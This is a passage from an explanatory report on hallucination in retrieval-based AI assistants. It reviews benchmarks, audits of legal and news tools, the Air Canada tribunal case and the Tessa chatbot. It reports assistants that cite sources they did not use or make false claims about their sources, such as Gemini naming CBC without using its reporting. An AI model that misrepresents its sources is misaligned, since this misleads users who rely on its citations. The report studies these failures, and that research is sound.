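Semnani and colleagues report that WikiChat did not sacrifice conversational quality. On a five-point scale, it averaged 4.9 for naturalness and 4.6 for informativeness, compared with 5.0 and 4.8 for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 gave these ratings itself, and differences are hard to detect when scores are so close to the maximum. The ratings did show a large difference for Atlas, an older retrieval model that mainly copied from the passages it retrieved. It scored only 3.7 for naturalness, although Wikipedia supported 88.8% of its claims.

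In a more persuasive test, 40 people were randomly assigned to chat with WikiChat or GPT-4, without knowing which, about a recent topic of their choice. Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and 42.9% of GPT-4's. Participants also rated WikiChat's replies higher (3.8 out of 5 against 3.4).

WikiChat's caution had drawbacks for participants. Six said that it had not answered some of their requests directly, and the researchers found that Wikipedia lacked the information they wanted. Five complained that it was slow. In the simulated conversations, its GPT-4 version took about 27 seconds per reply, compared with 6 seconds without retrieval. Some participants who praised GPT-4, however, had received many false statements without realizing it.

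### Recent models with web search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later models still had GPT-4's weakness on rare topics, using three-turn conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each reply, a language model playing the user asked a follow-up question. Except in programming, the tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge looked up and read the sources.

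The table shows the hallucination rates of two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5:

| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
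| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average failure rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. These rates mainly measure unsupported claims, not false ones. In the first three subjects, a claim fails if its source doesn't exist, if any detail of the citation is wrong, or if the source supports only part of the claim. For example, "Opened headphones may be returned within 14 days" would fail if the model cited the wrong page of the shop's website.

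Part of the improvement comes from search making citation easier, since a model without search has to cite exact sources from memory, which most human experts would also find difficult. For research papers, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share that the cited source did not fully support fell by a much smaller proportion, from 73.8% to 51.6%. With search, the model found real papers but still attributed things to them that they didn't contain.

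Opus 4.5 did much better on this last measure, where its rate fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues think the choice of sources explains the difference. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open directly, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia pages. A shop could likewise help its assistant by publishing its policy as an ordinary web page.

The judge doesn't count refusals such as "I would need to check that" as hallucinations, and it examines at most five claims from each reply. If 40% of claims are unsupported, a reply with five claims and a reply with twenty get the same score, although the longer one contains eight unsupported claims instead of two.

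The questions are deliberately hard, and the rates would be much lower for ordinary ones. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models have a rate of about 1%, even without browsing, on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. They also cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. That is close to the ceiling, since about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be wrong.

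#### Wrong answers and refusals

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report refusals separately. One of their tests has 2,104 factual questions that models must answer from memory, and another has 1,884 questions for which they can use a search engine. The share of wrong answers below is what remains after subtracting correct answers and refusals:

| Model | Correct, memory | Correct, search | Declined, memory | Declined, search | Wrong, memory | Wrong, search |
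|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 1.4% | 4.4% | 22.2% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 1.9% | 12.6% | 34.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 77.7% | 13.3% | 9.1% | 31.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 73.2% | 14.0% | 16.9% | 55.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 67.6% | 22.5% | 16.4% | 9.6% |

GPT-5 mini gave fewer wrong answers from memory than Gemini 3 Pro, but only because it declined two-thirds of the questions. With search, its wrong answers fell by 7 points and its correct answers rose by 52, so the error rate alone reflects little of the change. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same share of correct answers in both tests, but it refused more questions and gave fewer wrong answers when it could search.

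The two tests use different questions, so these differences don't measure the effect of search. The researchers deliberately made the search questions hard by removing those that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory. For some groups, they also removed or avoided questions that a Gemini model could answer with search. This may have put the Gemini models at a disadvantage.

Cheng and colleagues report one direct comparison. While building the search test, they gave a group of two-step questions to Gemini models of the time. Accuracy was 30% without search and 38% with it. A typical question asks for the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse, so the model must identify John Lennon and then find where he was born. Search may have helped so little because both steps have to succeed. "Can I still return the headphones I opened on the 3rd?" also takes two steps, because the model must find the 14-day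 rule and then count the days.

### When retrieval makes answers worse

In the HalluHard table, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate rose by 2.1 points on legal cases when it could search, and Opus 4.5's rose by 3.3 points on programming. With up to 1,500 claims or 600 replies per score, the 95% margins are at least 3 and 5 points respectively, so neither rise is clear evidence that search did harm. The results do suggest that search brought little benefit in these two cases. Search can clearly help with programming, since GPT-5.2's rate on those tasks halved with it.

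The evidence that too many passages cause harm is stronger. When Shuster and colleagues gave Fusion-in-Decoder 25 passages instead of 5, the share of replies with a false statement rose from 7.9% to 19.8%. The interval for this rise is roughly 2 to 21 points. RAG-Token's rate also rose, but by a smaller amount that could be due to chance. Its standard automatic scores improved at the same time, so a developer relying on them would have chosen the less accurate version.

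The extra passages give the model more material to mix up. *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* includes a conversation in which the system named Bruno Mars as a contributor to Cardi B's song "Bodak Yellow". The two had worked together on other songs, and the model combined facts from different pages.

A search can also return a page that lacks the answer. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article on deeplearning.ai, describes daily tests in February 2026 in which search-equipped models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered questions about BBC news reports in six languages. When a model retrieved a document without the necessary facts, it was more likely to answer incorrectly. All the tests allowed search, so they don't show whether the models would have done better from memory.

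For the shop, such a search could replace a true but unhelpful answer, that the return period depends on the shop, with a false one that looks well sourced. The model might find only the rule for unopened headphones, reply "Yes, within 30 days" and link to the shop's own page.

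## Error rates of hybrid assistants in use

Outside auditors usually can't switch off retrieval in a finished product the way researchers do in controlled experiments. So they can count the errors that remain, which matter most to the person relying on the answer, but not the errors that retrieval prevented.

Audits are most useful when they separate different kinds of error, because each kind suggests a different repair. For the headphones, the kinds might look like this:

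| Error | Example | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "You'll need the original box", which no page mentions | The generator |
| Misread source | "30 days", when the passages contain both rules | The generator |
| Outdated source | "14 days", from a page the shop forgot to update | The document collection or the search |
| Wrong citation | "14 days", with a link to the delivery page | The step that adds citations |

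The last column is only a first guess. For example, a model may invent a fact because the search found nothing useful, in which case the search needs fixing too.

### Legal research tools

Law is a hard test for retrieval because a decision can stay in a database long after a higher court has overruled it. Vendors of legal research tools nevertheless advertised RAG as a near-complete solution. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

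In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. A journal published the study in 2025, but the tools' answers date from March to May 2024.

The test had 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the evaluation, so they couldn't pick questions afterwards to make the tools look bad. They graded the answers by hand, and another grader who had only the written criteria agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48.

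An answer counted as hallucinated if it included a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. By this definition, "30 days" for opened headphones would be a hallucination, and so would "14 days" with a link to the delivery page. A refusal counted as incomplete, as did a correct answer without a citation. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, leaves out the incomplete answers:

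| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, complete answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but a lawyer would have very different experiences with them. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's lawyers, which often don't cover the question. When it gave a complete answer, that answer was wrong or badly sourced nearly half the time.

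Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350-word answers and still made as many mistakes per word as it does now, its error rate would rise from 21% to about 31%. Length could therefore explain a little under half of the gap between the two tools.

#### The comparison with GPT-4

The researchers also asked GPT-4 the questions without a database, and it hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. This suggests that retrieval helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. GPT-4 had instructions to cite cases and not to hedge unless necessary, which probably led it to answer some questions it should have declined. The legal tools also had their own instructions and checks.

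Part of the tools' advantage came from giving fewer direct answers. When Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

#### Where the legal errors came from

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these with the answers and look for likely causes. An answer could have more than one:

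| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

LexisNexis would probably have gained most from better search, and Westlaw from a generator whose output reflected its sources more accurately. The percentages are rough because the researchers could see which documents a tool retrieved, but not which passages the model received.

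Westlaw's misreadings could reverse the meaning of a case. According to one answer, a court had recognized players' intellectual property rights in the game Second Life, but the cited passage described an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant.

Some errors that seem to come from outdated sources were misreadings of current ones. Lexis+ AI, for example, presented a rule about searching cars as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. A newer database would not have prevented this error.

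Other answers did rely on outdated sources. Westlaw's tool described an exception to a legal doctrine without citing a source for it. The exception seems to come from a Missouri opinion that the state's supreme court had overruled. The researchers suspect that the tool adds citations after writing an answer and leaves out cases flagged as bad law. If so, readers see the false statement without the citation that would show them it is outdated.

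A citation can also be real but irrelevant. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. The plaintiff's name was Luther, which probably made the case look similar to the question.

A statement that looks invented can come from a retrieved document. For example, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. The claim seems to come from a 1996 court case that the tool had retrieved, so the model probably attributed the court's view to the wrong source.

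### News answers

The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organizers favored those on which most of the broadcasters had published something, without considering difficulty.

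Journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing that the source didn't contain. The table shows how many answers had a "significant" problem, in the journalists' judgment:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
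| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All | 45% | 31% |

The 45% figure includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing or unhelpful source, so the EBU's press release for the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates the result when it says that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and without Gemini the overall figure would be about 34%. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with rates from 18% to 22% across the four assistants.

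The journalists graded answers about their own organizations' reporting, which made them good at spotting distortions but may also have made them strict. Broadcasters worry about losing readers to these assistants, and CBC/Radio-Canada was suing OpenAI at the time.

#### Where the news errors came from

Invention is clearest in quotations. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had a significant problem with those quotes. Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, England, included two quotes that appeared in none of its sources and a third that it had reworded. A system that could only put text copied from its sources inside quotation marks would have avoided all three errors.

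Misreadings could be subtle. Gemini wrote that President Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to goods including "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for the two countries not doing enough to stop fentanyl trafficking.

Either retrieval or generation can cause an outdated answer. When a user asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article and wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. The article was probably right when the BBC published it, so either the search ranked it above newer pages or the generator ignored its date.

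Three assistants gave the wrong answer to "Who is the Pope?" weeks after Pope Francis died. Gemini cited nothing and may not have searched. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. It had the necessary information, so better retrieval alone wouldn't have fixed its mistake.

Wrong citations ranged from invented web addresses to real pages that didn't contain the claim. Gemini credited CBC News with several statements about the Los Angeles fires but linked to five other sites.

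The wording of the test questions may have contributed to this last error. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its reporting. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, compared with at most 4% for the other assistants. People who don't name a preferred source would probably see fewer of these errors.

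The study had no comparison without retrieval, so it can't show whether searching made the news answers better or worse.

#### Whether news answers have improved

The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers in that test to 37% of 237 in the later one. The 95% interval for this improvement would be about 6 to 22 points if the answers were independent, but the uncertainty is larger because several answers respond to the same question. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be due to chance.

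The first round used paid versions of some assistants, while the second used only free ones, which may hide some of the progress. On the other hand, the organizers had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so it included fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

The EBU doesn't seem to have repeated the study in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures.

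For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

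Testing a chatbot every day can reveal errors that a single test misses. If it gives an outdated answer on one day in five, for example, a one-day audit has an 80% chance of missing the problem.

### Customer service and medicine

Independent evidence is much scarcer for assistants built for one company's customers or one clinic's patients. The closest customer-service figure is the 6.4% error rate that experts found in 500 dialogues from Oracle's router, but they were reviewing the company's own system. In medicine, the team developing the maternal-health assistant in India likewise tested its own system. Neither evaluation replaces an outside audit of a product in ordinary use.

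Which?, a British consumer organization, tested general assistants on questions that a customer-service assistant might receive. Copilot wrote that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if their flight is canceled or delayed, which is false. ChatGPT wrote that travel insurance is mandatory to visit Europe's Schengen area, although only people traveling on a visa need it. Meta's assistant gave the wrong timings and amounts for flight-delay compensation.

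The first two answers turn a conditional rule into a general one. The search may have missed the condition, or the generator may have left it out. An auditor can't tell which happened from the wording of the answer alone and would need to see the retrieved passages, as Magesh and colleagues partly could.

### Old versions and unusual questions

Vendors can fairly object that the error rates in an audit describe products they have already replaced. LexisNexis, for example, released a second version of Lexis+ AI after the researchers finished testing the first in April 2024. The legal rates of 17% to 33% describe tools from spring 2024, and the news rate of 45% describes free assistants from mid-2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these figures should serve as an estimate of current error rates. Full Fact's more recent audit shows that outdated and overgeneralized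 answers still occur, but it used different questions and criteria, so it can't show how much the rates have changed.

A vendor could provide evidence that a new version has a lower error rate by rerunning the published questions, ideally along with new ones that developers couldn't have prepared for. The release alone isn't evidence of this. Vendors can also delay an audit by refusing access. Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test Westlaw's tool and agreed only after the researchers had released their first results.

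Another defense is to define hallucination more narrowly. With the second version, LexisNexis promised that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", but said it was not promising perfection. If this means only that each link leads to a real document, the answer about the fictional judge would pass, and so would a tool that linked every answer to the same famous case.

A stronger objection is that the questions don't represent ordinary use. Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates are not estimates for all the questions lawyers ask. They chose difficult ones to test the vendors' claim to have solved the problem. Suppose a tool hallucinates on 17% of hard questions and 4% of routine ones, and three-quarters of a firm's questions are routine. Its overall rate would be

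0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 4% ≈ 7%

That is much lower than 17% but far from zero. Only the vendors know the real mix of questions users ask. Dropping the most artificial questions, those with a false premise, wouldn't improve the tools' results, because the tools were most accurate on them.

Error rates in the news audit also varied widely by question. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A shop should therefore test an assistant on questions its own customers ask, including follow-ups. Each question in the legal audit started a new conversation, so the results provide little evidence about how assistants handle follow-ups such as "What if I've opened them?"

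### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's policy page, which stated that the policy did not apply after travel.

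Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for a partial refund within the 90 days. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

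People often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination, but the ruling doesn't establish how the chatbot worked. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about this. Several designs could have produced the same reply:

- A retrieval-based system could have sent a stored reply that was wrong or out of date. The airline would need to correct that reply.
- A generative system could have based the 90-day rule on other companies' policies in its training data. It would need access to the airline's own policy.
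- A hybrid system could have retrieved the policy page and misread it. It would need a better generator or a check of the reply against the page.

The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few companies let a language model write freely to customers. The timing is weak evidence that the reply was stored. The airline's plan to "update" the chatbot would fit any of the three explanations.

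The case does show that a link is a limited safeguard. The reply linked to the correct policy, but the customer relied on the reply itself, and the tribunal considered this reasonable.

### Tessa

More is known about the design of the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa, but the parties disagree about who approved it. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that researchers built Tessa with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit. The version they tested could send only a limited number of replies that people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said they chose this design because AI wasn't ready for these patients.

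Cass, which makes mental-health chatbots, operated Tessa. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said a 2022 system upgrade had added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. Tessa could then write new replies as well as send prepared ones. It's unclear from the accounts whether it retrieved documents first, and therefore whether this was RAG.

Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. In a 2023 statement quoted in the AI Incident Database, NEDA still described Tessa as a rule-based program that followed predetermined pathways. That fits Thompson's account, though NEDA could also have overlooked something in its contract.

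In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from a years-long eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa eventually suggested losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than the body uses. NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

The researchers' tests did not cover these replies, because the tested version could not produce them. A shop would have the same problem if it vetted 500 stored replies and then let a supplier add a generator without retesting the assistant.

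But prepared replies may not have been safe either. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder organization complained that Tessa told users to choose "healthy" snacks over foods such as chips. Rauws said this advice came from the scripted text, not from generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it and it was not part of the original program. If both are right, someone added an unsuitable prepared reply after the researchers' review.

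An ordinary fact-check might not have caught the problem with the advice given to Maxwell, who said it could sound harmless to most listeners. It was dangerous because it was given to someone with an eating disorder. Chatbots still make this kind of error on other subjects. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got their facts right but failed on context and judgment, in ways that could subtly legitimize conspiracy theories.
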